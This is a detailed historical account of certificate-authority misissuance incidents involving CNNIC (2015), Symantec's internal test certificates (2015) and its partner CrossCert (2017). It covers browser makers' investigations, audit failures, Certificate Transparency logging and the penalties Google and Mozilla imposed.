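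On March 30 Barnes proposed another way to spare existing customers. Mozilla would remove CNNIC's roots but temporarily trust its internal subordinate CAs directly, while preventing them from creating more subordinate CAs. Markham objected that some users had already told their browsers to distrust CNNIC's roots, and that adding the subordinate CAs separately would restore trust in CNNIC's certificates without those users' knowledge.

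In an April 1 update to its notice, Google said that a future version of Chrome would stop recognizing both CNNIC roots but would, for a limited time, still accept existing certificates on a public list. CNNIC could reapply after adopting better controls and logging all its certificates in CT. News reports called this a suspension. Virus Bulletin's *Google 'suspends' CNNIC from Chrome's certificate store* (2015) explained that a browser cannot really suspend a root, so Google was removing it and making exceptions.

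*Distrusting New CNNIC Certificates* (2015) announced that Mozilla's products would reject any CNNIC certificate with a start date of April 1, 2015, or later. Mozilla also asked CNNIC for a full list of its valid certificates, which Mozilla would publish to help people catch backdating. Mozilla reserved the right to act if someone later found a certificate with an earlier start date that was missing from the list. At first, the browser checked only the date. According to Mozilla's wiki, Firefox's code later included a list of the older certificates.

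Mozilla called CNNIC's conduct "egregious" and worse than earlier cases, especially because CNNIC had violated its own practice statement. It compared the case with that of TurkTrust, a Turkish CA that had issued subordinate CA certificates by mistake, whereas CNNIC had issued its certificate on purpose. In January 2013 Mozilla had blocked two of the mistaken certificates and delayed TurkTrust's application for a new root by about five months while TurkTrust underwent another audit.

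Mozilla's treatment of CNNIC is harder to reconcile with its treatment of Trustwave, which stayed in the root store even though it knew its customer would intercept traffic. Sleevi attributed the difference to some CAs having misunderstood the rules in 2012. By 2015 Mozilla had repeatedly told CAs what it expected, and CNNIC had confirmed in writing that it could lose all its certificates if it knowingly misissued any.

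### CNNIC's protest and the charge of bias

In *Clarification on some media's claim* (2015), published on March 25, CNNIC denied that it had issued any certificate for interception and said MCS had used its certificates only in a protected lab. It reserved the right to take legal action. In its *Declaration* (2015) of April 2, CNNIC called Google's decision "unacceptable and unintelligible". Google had described the decision as the result of a joint investigation and praised CNNIC for taking "proactive steps". CNNIC also assured existing customers that their interests would not suffer, which was true in Chrome as long as Google kept its list.

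Others thought the browser makers were treating CNNIC unfairly. The security researcher Peter Gutmann argued in the Mozilla debate that many CAs had broken the Baseline Requirements and that CNNIC's opponents were using the case as an excuse to remove it. Markham disputed several of his examples and said the implied accusation disappointed him. On the CA/Browser Forum's mailing list, Richard Wang (2015) of WoSign, a Chinese CA, complained that Comodo and TurkTrust had kept their roots after false Google certificates appeared under them. Sleevi referred him to Mozilla's report, and Wang replied that he found it clear.

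### GreatFire's charge of state interception

CNNIC operated under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the government's internet regulator. When Mozilla first accepted CNNIC's root, LWN described a "firestorm of protest". GreatFire had been calling for the root's removal since January 2013. In *Evidence shows CNNIC and CAC behind MITM attacks*, the group claimed that Google's notice was "concrete proof" of CNNIC's complicity in interception. Its co-founder Charlie Smith went further in Infosecurity Magazine's *Buck Stops With Beijing Over Google MITM Attack*, saying the case proved that CNNIC and the regulator were behind attacks on users of Outlook, iCloud, Yahoo and GitHub over more than two years.

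GreatFire said it had evidence that some of those attacks came from China's internet backbone. The MCS certificates came from a firewall in an Egyptian company's lab. Langley judged the companies' explanation consistent with the facts and saw no sign of abuse. By April 1, Google and CNNIC believed that nobody had used the certificates outside MCS's test network. GreatFire's post cites no certificate from the earlier attacks that was signed under CNNIC's root, so it does not connect them to the MCS case.

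MCS's firewall had issued the false certificates for Google and other sites, but Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2015* (2015) reported that CNNIC had been issuing them. In *Google, Mozilla revoke authority of CNNIC after breach of trust* (2015), the Committee to Protect Journalists, which welcomed the decision to distrust CNNIC, described the case more cautiously as a security lapse.

Much of the evidence for the innocent explanation came from the companies at fault. Markham acknowledged this weakness and said it was common in misissuance cases. MCS's managing director, Amr Farouk, offered firewall logs but said he would hold the test lab for only two days, after which the logs might no longer be available. Another participant, Daniel Micay, suggested that the Chinese military would naturally use a distant company as cover.

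Micay's theory is hard to rule out, but carelessness explains the known facts better. A spy agency testing a secret interception tool would have had good reason to avoid opening Google's sites in Chrome, because Google's own browser was especially likely to expose the tool. The danger GreatFire warned about was still real, because CNNIC could have signed another subordinate CA for the state at any time while browsers trusted its root.

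GreatFire also reported that Chinese censors had suppressed news of the case. According to *CNNIC censored Google and Mozilla's posts about CNNIC CA* (2015), the blogger William Long deleted his translation of Google's notice after a provincial government office phoned him. The censorship is weak evidence of what happened in Cairo, because officials could have wanted to hide either an embarrassing mistake or an attack.

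## Symantec, 2015: test certificates for google.com made by its own staff

The security software company Symantec bought VeriSign's certificate business in August 2010 and issued certificates under brands such as VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL. On the evening of September 14, 2015, its Thawte CA signed an EV precertificate for google.com and www.google.com. Google had neither requested nor approved it. Four days later, Google's *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) traced the precertificate to a test inside Symantec.

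Unlike Trustwave and CNNIC, which had given signing power to other companies, Symantec had its certificates made by its own employees, who were testing its products with access they had for that work. No evidence emerged that any of them wanted to impersonate Google. But the precertificate was one of more than 2,700 that Symantec's staff had made in breach of the rules, some as early as 2009.

### How the precertificate reached the public logs

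Symantec's quality assurance (QA) team tested new features before release. Symantec's *Test Certificates Incident Final Report*, published on October 2, 2015, describes a tool the testers used to apply for certificates automatically. The tool generated a key pair and sent the CA a request containing the public key and a domain name. If the test involved an EV certificate, Symantec's validation specialists, called the authentication team, had to approve the request through a special procedure for internal tests. Company policy allowed this procedure only for domains Symantec owned, but testers entered other companies' domains and the authentication team approved the requests. The production system then signed the google.com precertificate, which chained to a root that browsers trusted.

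The system also sent the precertificate to public CT logs. Chrome had required logging for EV certificates since January 1, 2015, and Symantec logged its EV certificates by default. The entry appeared in logs run by Google and by DigiCert, another CA, where Google found it. Google added the public key to the revocation data that Chrome downloads. But the precertificate was valid for only one day and had probably expired before Symantec learned of it on September 16.

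Detection took at most about two days, but only because the testers were working on an EV certificate. Symantec did not yet routinely log its other certificates, so the same mistake with an ordinary certificate for google.com would probably have left no public record.

Symantec gave two accounts of the discovery. In its October report, Symantec wrote that it "first discovered and immediately disclosed" the problem on September 18. In answers to Mozilla in 2017, it changed the date to September 16 and noted that someone outside the company had reported the problem. The later account matches Google's better, and it means that none of Symantec's own controls had caught the testers.

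Nobody in the public debate tried to excuse the incident by saying that Symantec had made only a precertificate. Markham (2015) brought the case to Mozilla's policy list in *Pre-cert misissuance*. Rob Stradling of the CA Comodo replied there by quoting the CT specification, which treats precertificates and certificates as equal, and Brian Smith observed that Symantec itself had written "certificates".

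### Dismissals two days after the discovery

Symantec announced on September 18 that it had dismissed the employees involved. Quentin Liu, a vice president of engineering, said they had not followed company policies, according to Help Net Security's *Symantec fires employees who issued rogue Google certificates*. He said there were a small number of test certificates for three domains, all made that week, and that there had never been "any danger to the Internet". Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Sacks Staff After Issuing Unauthorized Google Certs* quotes Symantec as saying that it held itself to a "no compromise" standard for such breaches and that dismissal "was the only call we could make". Mozilla later said three people had been dismissed.

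The company had known about the problem for two days and believed it involved three domains. On Mozilla's list, Smith remarked that people had been fired for worse reasons. Phillip Hallam-Baker, another participant, suggested an organizational cause. He thought the CA's controls, which specialists had brought over from the US National Security Agency, had worked well for 20 years and then eroded.

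### Three root causes

In the October 2 report, Symantec blamed "specific individuals" who had violated established policies in "each isolated case". Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a list of the company's failings compiled in 2017, quotes a later, fuller explanation in which Symantec gave three root causes.

One cause was that some QA staff had access to old tools that let them obtain a limited number of test certificates without review by the authentication team. The tool used in the September incident dated from 2006, four years before Symantec bought the business. Symantec limited it to a small group of privileged testers, but until October 2015 no software stopped them from entering somebody else's domain.

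Even when test requests went to the authentication team, its specialists did not consistently carry out every check if the request came from a Symantec colleague, and some of them requested test certificates themselves. Two teams were supposed to cooperate before the CA signed an EV test certificate, but the second team seems to have trusted the first because it knew the people there. Confirming a colleague's identity was easy, but it did not show whether Google had agreed to a certificate for google.com.

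The remaining cause accounted for the vast majority of the certificates. Symantec often tested with made-up, unregistered domain names, such as symantectest01.com. The Baseline Requirements had allowed this for ordinary certificates because they counted unregistered domains among the internal names that companies use on their own networks. The CA/Browser Forum then voted to delete the words that covered unregistered domains, and the change took effect on April 3, 2014. Symantec did not update its internal policy for test certificates, so from then on testers who followed that policy broke the industry's rules. Those rules had never allowed unregistered names in EV certificates.

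A certificate for an unregistered domain can't be used to impersonate anyone until somebody registers the name. Symantec considered the risk even lower than for its other test certificates. Wilson (2015), in *Symantec Test Cert Misissuance Incident*, wrote that Mozilla did not think these certificates dangerous enough to block in Firefox. They matter more as evidence that, for a year and a half, Symantec's staff broke a rule the company should have known well, since it was a founding member of the body that wrote it.

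Kurt Roeckx, a participant in the discussion Wilson had opened, asked why Symantec had signed test certificates with a real CA. A private test CA would have made them harmless, because no outside browser would have accepted them. Gervase Markham of Mozilla guessed that the testers wanted realistic conditions with standard root stores, but said a test CA might have worked in some cases. Symantec could also have tested under those conditions without breaking any rules by using domains it owned.

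### From 23 certificates to thousands

Symantec said it had conducted an "exhaustive" review of more than 100,000 test certificates, going back to 1995, for its October 2 report. It had found 23 improper certificates: six for Google's domains, seven for domains of the browser maker Opera, and ten for three organizations that had not agreed to be named.

Google checked the claim against the public logs. In *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, Sleevi (2015) reported that Google found several more questionable certificates with "a few minutes of work" and shared them with the other root programs on October 6. Sleevi did not describe the search. Markham noted that the Symantec test certificates he had seen before named Symantec as the organization, so anyone could easily have looked for suspicious certificates by searching the logs for that name next to a domain that Symantec did not own.

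Symantec reopened its investigation on October 8 after what it called follow-on questions from industry partners. The revised edition of Symantec's *Test Certificates Incident Final Report* (2015) added 164 certificates for domains belonging to 76 owners and disclosed the certificates for unregistered domains. Symantec first put these at 3,073, as Wilson reported, and reduced the figure to 2,548 on October 13. Sleevi's post of October 28 gives 2,458 but cites Symantec's announcement, so two digits were probably transposed.

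The count for registered domains was uncertain too. Stradling went through Symantec's list and found 184 different certificates, not 164. He and Charles Reiss, who had taken part in the CNNIC debate, then discovered that public websites had used some of the supposed test certificates. One was in use on a server of the content delivery company Akamai in June 2011, and another on a company's remote-access site in January 2013. A third, for an Australian domain, was still on a working server after it had expired and Symantec had revoked it.

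Rick Andrews of Symantec replied that the Akamai and remote-access certificates had been properly issued, and that the Australian owner had authorized and installed the third. If so, the certificates were harmless, but Symantec's second review had wrongly listed real customers' certificates as improper tests. Its first review had missed well over a hundred certificates. The company evidently could not tell from its own records which certificates were tests.

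In its October 2 report, Symantec said it had added technical controls so that no tool could request test certificates for domains it did not own. But according to dates it later gave Mozilla, it issued the last of the main group of certificates for unregistered domains on October 6. It issued six more by March 7, 2016, through a test account with a list of approved domains.

Symantec's regular self-checks should have exposed the practice earlier. Reiss asked whether any of the certificates had appeared in the company's quarterly 3 percent samples. If those samples included test certificates, they should have contained dozens of the 2,548 certificates for unregistered domains. But reviewers who compared those certificates with Symantec's outdated policy would have found nothing wrong.

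### Keeping the certificates' names secret

Mozilla planned to add the 164 certificates to OneCRL, Firefox's blocklist, and the work took until late April 2016. In *Add Symantec Test Certs to OneCRL*, Wilson first asked which ones still needed blocking, since Firefox already rejects expired certificates. Symantec identified 51 unexpired ordinary certificates for domains owned by others and listed the EV certificates separately.

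Wilson wanted to see the domain names before deciding what to block. Andrews replied that some of the owners had explicitly asked Symantec not to disclose more, and that only Google and Opera had agreed to publication. David Keeler, who was working on Mozilla's blocklist, could not find the ordinary certificates in any CT log and asked whether Symantec would add them. Andrews said it had no plans to.

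Firefox can block a certificate by its serial number and issuer, so its users did not need to know the names. But outside researchers needed them to check Symantec's count and to ask owners whether the certificates really had been unauthorized. Google had shown how valuable such checks were by spending a few minutes with the logs.

### The claim that the keys no longer existed

Symantec maintained throughout that the certificates had endangered nobody. To misuse a certificate, an attacker would have needed its private key, and Symantec said the test tool created each key in memory and destroyed it without saving it. The company also said the certificates had never left its test labs or the QA test machine.

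The second claim can't be literally true, because Google had found the google.com precertificate in a public log. Symantec mentioned the logging in the same report and argued that it did not make the certificate usable. That is correct, because a log holds no private keys. Stradling found more log entries, including EV certificates for the test name evgabrieltest.bbtest.com and for 123Symantec.com. The 123Symantec.com certificate also covered san2.com, a domain that belonged to someone else. Markham suggested reading Symantec's statement charitably, as claiming only that the private keys had stayed inside the company. In 2017 Mozilla still wrote that it was unclear how the original statement could be true.

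The claim about the keys mattered more. It rested on the design of one tool, and Symantec made the claim when it knew of only 23 certificates. Reiss asked whether it also applied to the 164 discovered later, and Markham forwarded the question to Symantec. Two weeks after that, Roeckx wrote that he had seen no reply. The doubt was reasonable, because members of the authentication team had requested some test certificates themselves, and Symantec did not say whether they had used the same tool. An employee who generated a key pair on an ordinary computer could have kept the private key.

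Google wanted an outside auditor to test the claim. Sleevi listed three things to examine: whether the tool had ever exposed private keys to employees, whether an employee could use it to obtain a certificate for a key the employee controlled, and whether Symantec adequately protected its audit logs from tampering. The second check was needed because, even if the tool always destroyed the keys it made, an employee might have been able to give it a public key made elsewhere. The third was needed because an investigator would have to rely on the logs to answer the first two questions.

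Mozilla adopted the same three points. In 2016, Wilson's *Symantec Action Items regarding misissued test certs* recorded what Symantec had done about them. The company had hired the accounting firm Deloitte to look for more misissued certificates among the roughly 2.18 million active on November 3, 2015. Deloitte scored the certificates for risk using a method Symantec approved, then checked the paperwork of the riskiest by hand and took a statistical sample of the rest. KPMG, Symantec's regular auditor, had reviewed the company's controls in its annual audit and was to carry out a further assessment.

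Deloitte's task was only to find active bad certificates, which did not settle whether an employee could have held a private key. The passages from Symantec that Wilson quoted describe KPMG's review in general terms and give no finding on the keys, but she closed the matter as complete. In its later list, Mozilla did not accept Symantec's claim, writing that Symantec personnel "would have had access to the public and private keys".

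Actual harm still seems unlikely. Nobody reported an attack that used one of the certificates, and Google saw no reason to think its users had been at risk. A one-day precertificate, which browsers reject anyway, would have been of little use for spying. But the evidence did not support Symantec's claim that the certificates "never posed a risk to anyone". A dishonest tester with the same access might have been able to obtain a certificate for a bank or a webmail provider, and until someone had examined the tool and the logs, Symantec's word was the only evidence that this had not happened.

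### What the 2015 audits found

Symantec's audits for December 2014 to November 2015 confirmed that the test certificates were part of a wider problem. In statements accompanying the audits, management admitted that unauthorized employees had been able to issue certificates. The company had also failed to renew background checks on trusted staff every five years as required, to review application and system logs, and to keep physical security records for long enough.

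Two of these failings began too late to explain certificates that staff had been making since 2009. According to the dates Symantec gave Mozilla in 2017, log reviews lapsed from September 2015 to January 2016, and background checks fell behind from October 2015 to June 2016. The lapse in log reviews is still awkward for Symantec, because it began in the month the google.com precertificate became public, while the company was assuring browser makers that it had the problem under control.

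The excessive access was much older. When asked about unauthorized employees, Symantec pointed to its test tool from 2006. It stopped the misuse of the tool in October 2015, then reviewed access rights across its systems until June 2016, removing any that employees did not need for their jobs. The first report, by contrast, had described the misuse of a tool by a few people.

Mozilla raised no objection when it received the audit reports. It admitted this in its 2017 list and concluded that it could not fairly punish Symantec later for the audit findings alone. The audits for the first half of 2016 repeated many of the same findings. Symantec had split the year into two audit periods, and Mozilla suspected that it did so to keep exceptions from applying to the whole year. Symantec said some problems had taken months to fix. It did not finish identifying and revoking the improper test certificates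 until March 16, 2016.

Auditors also had little success finding the test certificates. Symantec dated the first improper one for a registered domain to January 2, 2009, so auditors had more than six years to notice the practice before an outsider reported it.

### Compulsory logging as a penalty

Google announced its penalty on October 28. From June 1, 2016, all certificates that Symantec itself issued would have to comply with Chrome's CT policy, and sites using new certificates that did not comply might trigger a warning page. Sleevi found it "obviously concerning" that a CA could not establish the extent of such a long-running problem even after an alert and an audit. He argued that logging ordinary certificates would have shown the problem much more clearly and might have exposed it sooner.

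The penalty targeted the gap in logging that had hidden the practice. Until then, an employee who obtained an ordinary certificate for someone else's domain could expect it to work in Chrome without appearing in any log. Under the new rule, Chrome would not readily accept such a certificate unless it was logged, and the domain's owner could find it in the log.

Google's logging requirement was also mild. Symantec had already promised on October 12 to support logging for all its certificates, and expected to finish most of the work by the end of 2015. Google made this mandatory but set a later deadline. Two years after that deadline, Chrome applied the same requirement to every other CA. Google had required CNNIC to log all its certificates before applying to return to Chrome's root store, but in 2015 it let Symantec stay.

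Google also asked Symantec to explain publicly why it had missed the certificates that Google found, and to give a cause for each breach of the rules. Symantec had to provide a repair timetable, which it could keep confidential, and undergo a new assessment against the industry's audit standards once the repairs were complete.

Wilson proposed that Mozilla adopt most of the same requirements, including publication in CT. Eric Mill, another participant, asked whether Firefox would enforce the logging itself or Mozilla would check by other means, and the discussion ended there. If Firefox still accepted unlogged certificates, its users would gain protection only through other people's monitoring.

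Logging could help attackers target Symantec's customers. Peter Kurrasch, writing as an attacker, said he looked forward to compiling a list of them from the logs. He would send each one a message about Symantec's troubles with a link to check their own certificates, and the link would install malware. Another commenter wanted Symantec to warn customers at renewal that it had broken the rules and might lose browsers' trust. Wilson rejected this because she had no useful action to recommend to them. She wrote that moving to another CA would not guarantee better security.

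Some critics thought Symantec had been punished too lightly. In the discussion of Wilson's action items, one commenter asked how many times a CA was allowed to fail and why Mozilla had treated CNNIC differently. Wilson referred the commenter to Mozilla's policies and earlier discussions. The incidents differed in that CNNIC had knowingly given an unaudited company the power to sign for any domain, while Symantec's own staff had made the test certificates. Symantec was also much larger. Markham had counted several hundred CNNIC certificates, but removing Symantec would have threatened millions, and a browser maker that did so would have had to explain the broken websites to its users. No one at Google or Mozilla gave this risk as the reason for the milder penalty, but it would have been hard to ignore.

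### Whether dismissing staff addressed the cause

The dismissals had some justification. Symantec's policy explicitly restricted test certificates to domains the company owned, and the people who requested and approved one for google.com disregarded it. A CA also has good reason to show employees that it takes such a rule seriously.

About 93 percent of the roughly 2,700 misissued certificates in Symantec's October 2015 count were for unregistered domains, and the staff who made most of those were following a policy that the company had neglected to update. Staff had begun using strangers' domains under VeriSign, before Symantec owned the business. Mozilla concluded from the numbers that improper test certificates had been "common practice at Symantec". Replacing three employees would not have changed the policy, closed the tool or made the authentication team treat colleagues like other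 applicants.

Before Symantec completed its explanation, Reiss had worried that the company would name employees' failure to follow procedures as the root cause, which would give little insight into how to change the Baseline Requirements and Mozilla's policies to prevent misissuance. He wanted Mozilla to find out what should have stopped the employees, such as training, monitoring, the design of the issuing software or a test CA.

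Symantec began requiring senior managers in QA and production operations to justify any use of a privileged test tool, and the heads of engineering and policy compliance to approve it. It promised to review access rights every quarter, and it retrained its testers and authentication staff to handle test certificates like commercial ones. It also planned for its software to reject domains that the company did not own.

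The software check failed at first. Wilson noticed a few recent test certificates in the logs, and Symantec explained that its programmers had set the check to run after the system signed a certificate. Symantec moved the check so that it ran before the CA signed either the precertificate or the certificate. This fix did more to prevent a repeat than the dismissals had, because it did not rely on testers or reviewers to follow the policy.

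The new training was also limited to Symantec's own staff. Several outside companies worked as its registration authorities and could get certificates issued in its name. When asked about these partners in January 2017, Symantec said it had not trained them because they had no access to the tool involved. By then it was investigating one of them, the South Korean company CrossCert, for misissuing certificates through the ordinary system.

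## Symantec's partners, 2017: overridden warnings and the removal of a leading CA

CrossCert was the first of Symantec's registration authorities (RAs) to come under suspicion. On January 19, 2017, Ayer (2017) reported to Mozilla's policy list, in *Misissued/Suspicious Symantec Certificates*, certificates that the domain owners had not requested. CrossCert had issued them all, and its managers had released most of the orders after Symantec's software put them on hold. The investigation spread to Symantec's other partners, and by July Google and Mozilla had decided to stop trusting certificates from Symantec's own systems, a process that took until late 2018.

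### How the logs led to CrossCert

Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, found the certificates by searching CT logs. Four of them, dated July 14, 2016, were for example.com. ICANN, which owns the domain, told him it had not authorized them. Other certificates covered test.com, test1.com, test2.com and similar names, most of which belonged to unrelated owners who were unlikely to have ordered a certificate together. A third group listed "test" as both the organization and the city, and Korea as the country.

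Three of the example.com certificates listed "Crosscert" as the organization, and one of the others also covered CrossCert's own domain. Without these clues, an outsider could not have identified the partner, because CrossCert used the same subordinate CAs as Symantec's own staff. Symantec later admitted that nothing in a certificate reliably showed which of them had issued it.

Symantec's first report (2017) attributed 127 of the certificates to CrossCert, 21 from 2010 to 2012 and 106 from July 2016 or later. The compulsory logging that Sleevi had announced after the 2015 test certificates helped expose this similar practice at a partner, but detection was still slow. Ayer's report came six months after CrossCert issued the four example.com certificates, which it had revoked on the day of issue. By then only 31 of the 127 were still valid, and Symantec revoked them the day after his report.

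### A warning that CrossCert could override

Four partners, CrossCert and the Latin American companies Certisign, Certsuperior and Certisur, could carry out every step of issuing a certificate for Symantec, from checking an applicant to triggering the CA's signature. *Symantec Response T* (Medin, 2017), an account of the affair that Symantec's policy manager posted in April, describes how software screened each order for well-known brands, phrases common in scams and risky words such as "test". If the software found a match, it held the order until a trained person at Symantec or the partner had investigated and cleared the flag.

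At CrossCert, staff needed their own managers' approval to clear the "test" flag. The managers gave it, and nobody asked Symantec what the flag meant. By Symantec's categories, this happened with 103 of the 106 recent certificates. The other three were for example.com. The software didn't flag those orders because they didn't contain "test", and CrossCert's staff failed to complete the ordinary checks on them.

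CrossCert issued 94 of the 127 certificates under a trial offer that it introduced in 2016. The offer let customers check whether their users' devices recognized Symantec's roots before buying more certificates. CrossCert wrote "test" in the organization field so that it could easily find and revoke the trial certificates afterward. It said that the 21 older certificates had also been for customers' tests, and that the remaining 12 had been for its own. No evidence emerged of bribery or of an attempt to impersonate a website.

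Medin wrote that the software's false positive rate was high and that staff cleared most flags after checking them by hand. With so many flags, one more clearance would not have stood out, but a summary of overrides would have shown that CrossCert cleared the same flag about a hundred times in three months. Mozilla asked whether Symantec reviewed its override logs regularly, occasionally or ever. Symantec answered "No" and promised to start.

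Symantec's software refused orders with short keys, outdated algorithms or excessive validity periods, and partners could not override those refusals. But Symantec left the most important check, whether the applicant controlled the domain, to the partners' staff. After the 2015 incident, it had introduced retraining and domain restrictions for its own testers, but these did not cover partners. For partners, it relied on existing training and on a new screen for likely test certificates, which they could override.

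CrossCert maintained that it had checked the domains properly. Jakob Bohm, a participant in the discussion Ayer had started, pointed out that if so, the certificates would have done little harm, since a visitor would have seen "test" in place of a company's name. But at least one certificate would have failed a proper check. It was for dev119money.com, which nobody had registered and so nobody could have shown they controlled. The registered domain was 119money.com, and someone had left out the dot after "dev".

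### 127 certificates or 30,000

Ayer had searched for conspicuous words, so his list could not show how CrossCert handled ordinary orders. KPMG, Symantec's auditor, scanned CrossCert's certificates and picked out 12 more that looked suspicious. Six had numbers in the city field, including Bangladeshi postal codes. The other six belonged to real organizations with "test" in their names.

Symantec asked CrossCert for its records on all 12, and CrossCert could not prove that it had checked any of them. Nick Lamb, another participant, reasoned that the six with legitimate names were an almost arbitrary sample of CrossCert's work, so many or even all of its other certificates might lack records too. Symantec revoked the 12 and promised to revalidate every valid CrossCert certificate, of which there were more than 10,000, according to Mozilla. It also promised to review the paperwork for more than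 20,000 certificates from the other three partners and revalidate those with deficient checks.

These are probably the certificates behind the figure Google published on March 23. The Chrome team's proposal said the number of misissued certificates had grown from 127 to "at least 30,000". Markham (2017) later forwarded the proposal to Mozilla's list in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*. In iTnews' *Symantec slams Google's TLS cert penalty measures*, Symantec executive Roxane Divol called the number untrue and said there had been 127, which had caused "no consumer harm".

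Nobody showed that 30,000 certificates had gone to the wrong people, so Google's wording was misleading if readers took it to mean that. But Symantec's figure was too low even by the company's own records, because it left out the 12 certificates Symantec had revoked in January. It also consisted mainly of certificates found by a search for odd words. The number of certificates that partners issued without a proper check was somewhere between the two figures, but the missing records made it impossible to establish exactly.

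The size of the problem mattered because the rules required a CA to revoke a certificate within 24 hours of learning that it had been issued in breach of them. Symantec refused to revoke all the partners' certificates. Medin argued that revocation disrupts the organizations that rely on a certificate and should be reserved for clear security risks. Sleevi asked in reply which clause of the Baseline Requirements allowed this, and whether Symantec thought it could ignore requirements it disagreed with.

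Revoking on this scale was possible. TechTarget's *23,000 Symantec certificates revoked following leak of private keys* reports that DigiCert revoked about 23,000 Symantec certificates in 2018, during a dispute with Trustico, a former reseller. Those certificates' private keys had been exposed, so they would also have met Symantec's standard for revocation. Symantec was asking for time to find out whether the partners' certificates posed a risk. Its review of the other three partners relied on their own logs, which Mozilla considered suspect.

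### Why the audits missed it

Symantec gave partners detailed instructions and made their staff pass an exam every year. To check whether partners followed the instructions, Symantec relied on reports from the partners' own auditors under WebTrust, an audit scheme for CAs. It confirmed to Mozilla that it had no other way of checking how partners validated applicants.

Ernst & Young's Korean firm had given CrossCert a clean report for the year to June 30, 2016. The first of the new test certificates came two weeks after that year ended, and the older ones had expired by 2013, so an auditor of that year's certificates would have seen none of the 127. The timing doesn't explain why nobody had noticed the poor records, although the auditor's sample was small. In answers dated February 12, Symantec (2017) said it had recently learned that the sample contained 25 certificates.

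The audit also left out some of the subordinate CAs that CrossCert could use. The journalist Hanno Böck noticed this five days after Ayer's post, when he compared the published audit report with the test certificates and found that some came from GeoTrust and Thawte CAs that the report did not list. Symantec had accepted the report without noticing the omission. When Symantec asked for an explanation, Ernst & Young first said CrossCert had not disclosed all the CAs. Later it said CrossCert had disclosed them but reduced the number to be sampled for budgetary reasons. If the second explanation is true, the auditor knew about the limit and didn't mention it in the report. CrossCert had drawn up the list of CAs itself, so it decided how much of its work the auditor would see.

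Deloitte reported in 2016 that its audit of Certsuperior had found people outside trusted roles with access to validation requests, and that staff without technical skill or independence had run the network security scans. Deloitte also could not read the company's published practice statement. Mozilla's blunter summary was that untrusted staff had access to issuance and poorly trained people were issuing certificates. Symantec gave Certsuperior 90 days to fix everything, and Deloitte confirmed that it had. But nobody checked the certificates Certsuperior had issued in the meantime until Symantec closed the partner program. Symantec also did not tell Mozilla about the bad report.

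Certisur had never been audited against the Baseline Requirements, even though Symantec relied on audits to know whether its partners met them. Certisign's auditor in Brazil used an outdated version of the criteria and gave contradictory dates for the audit period. Symantec stopped accepting reports from Ernst & Young in both Korea and Brazil.

Mozilla thought it was luck that the other partners had not done what CrossCert did. Outsiders could not have learned about the partners' failings from the audit of Symantec itself, because a bad report on a partner did not lead to a reservation in the report on Symantec.

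Symantec announced the end of the partner program on February 12, less than four weeks after Ayer's post. Mozilla called Symantec's reaction swift and comprehensive. From then on, Symantec's own staff would check applicants and control issuance. Certsuperior, Certisign and Certisur could apply to collect documents for Symantec. CrossCert could not, but remained eligible to resell Symantec's certificates. In January, Sleevi had asked whether Symantec's treatment of CrossCert met the "no compromise" standard by which Symantec had dismissed its own employees in 2015. Symantec replied that its steps were appropriate.

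### Other customers and partners

The matter remained open after the partner program ended, because Mozilla was compiling a list of Symantec's failings that went well beyond CrossCert. Three of the four partners had issued EV certificates in 2014 and 2015 without the required audits. When Symantec discovered this, it rechecked the applicants and found their details in order. But it apparently left the partners able to do it again, and it did not report the certificates to Mozilla as misissued.

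The bank UniCredit had a subordinate CA from Symantec with no technical limits on the domains it could sign for. UniCredit repeatedly issued certificates whose contents broke the rules, and it had no proper audit. Symantec knew about the missing audit but left UniCredit off a list of subordinate CAs it gave Mozilla in 2016, which Symantec later called an oversight. That year Symantec told the bank to stop issuing certificates but planned to leave the subordinate CA valid until November 30. Symantec revoked the CA only after the bank issued another certificate in October.

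Symantec had also signed certificates for a CA in the US government's certificate system, which made browsers trust certificates from government CAs that nobody had audited for public use. Symantec said it had been looking into the arrangement since 2014, but it did not tell Mozilla, and it let the last certificate expire in July 2016 instead of revoking it. None of this involved CrossCert, but in each case Symantec had let another organization produce trusted certificates and had then been slow to act on signs of trouble.

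### Google's first proposal and Symantec's objections

In its proposal of March 23, 2017, the Chrome team said it no longer had confidence in Symantec's certificate issuance over the past several years. It proposed limiting how long Symantec certificates could last, rather than removing the company's roots. Chrome 59 would reject any certificate with a total validity of more than 33 months, and later versions would lower the limit in steps to nine months in Chrome 64. Symantec's customers would have to replace their certificates gradually, with new checks each time. From Chrome 61, newly issued certificates could last at most nine months, which would limit the effects of any further misissuance to that period.

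Chrome would also immediately stop displaying the special status of Symantec's EV certificates, for at least a year, because Google did not believe Symantec had adequately checked the organizations named in them. In *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates*, Böck (2017) called the steps "very severe".

Silicon's *Google And Symantec Clash Over Certificate 'Failures'* reports that Symantec called Google's announcement unexpected and "irresponsible", and said it hoped Google had not meant to create doubt about Symantec's certificates. In the same reply, Symantec disputed Google's figure of 30,000 misissued certificates and put the number at 127. It did not dispute that CrossCert had overridden the flags, but regarded this as one partner's failure, which it had already dealt with.

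Mozilla moved more slowly, and in April Markham (2017) told the policy list that Mozilla would let Symantec present its own remediation plan before deciding anything. Google circulated a revised proposal on May 19, and Markham expected it to become the basis for talks between Symantec, Google and Mozilla.

### The agreed plan

Darin Fisher of the Chrome team announced the final version of Google's plan on July 27. By December 1, 2017, an independent company would take over issuing certificates for Symantec, using new systems and keys. Symantec could rebuild its own systems in the meantime. Unlike Google's March proposal, the final plan took signing out of Symantec's control, but it gave Symantec's customers longer to adapt.

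Chrome would drop the old certificates in two stages. Chrome 66, due on April 17, 2018, would reject any Symantec certificate issued before June 1, 2016. These were the riskiest because Symantec had not been required to log them, so outsiders could not tell how many were bad. Chrome 70, due on October 23, 2018, would reject every certificate from the old systems, whatever its date. That removed most of the incentive for backdating, which had worried browser makers in CNNIC's case, because a backdated certificate would stop working in October at the latest, or in April if dated before June 2016.

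Markham had wanted to reject the older group of certificates from December 1, 2017, and Mozilla had to decide whether to act before Google. Alex Gaynor argued on the policy list that four months was enough time to replace a certificate, and that a CA should not gain from dragging out the process. J.C. Jones also thought December was practical, but he wanted Mozilla to match Google. He reasoned that Chrome's much larger user base would be exposed until April whatever Mozilla did, and that if Mozilla acted in December, it would have to spend five months explaining to Firefox users why some sites worked only in Chrome.

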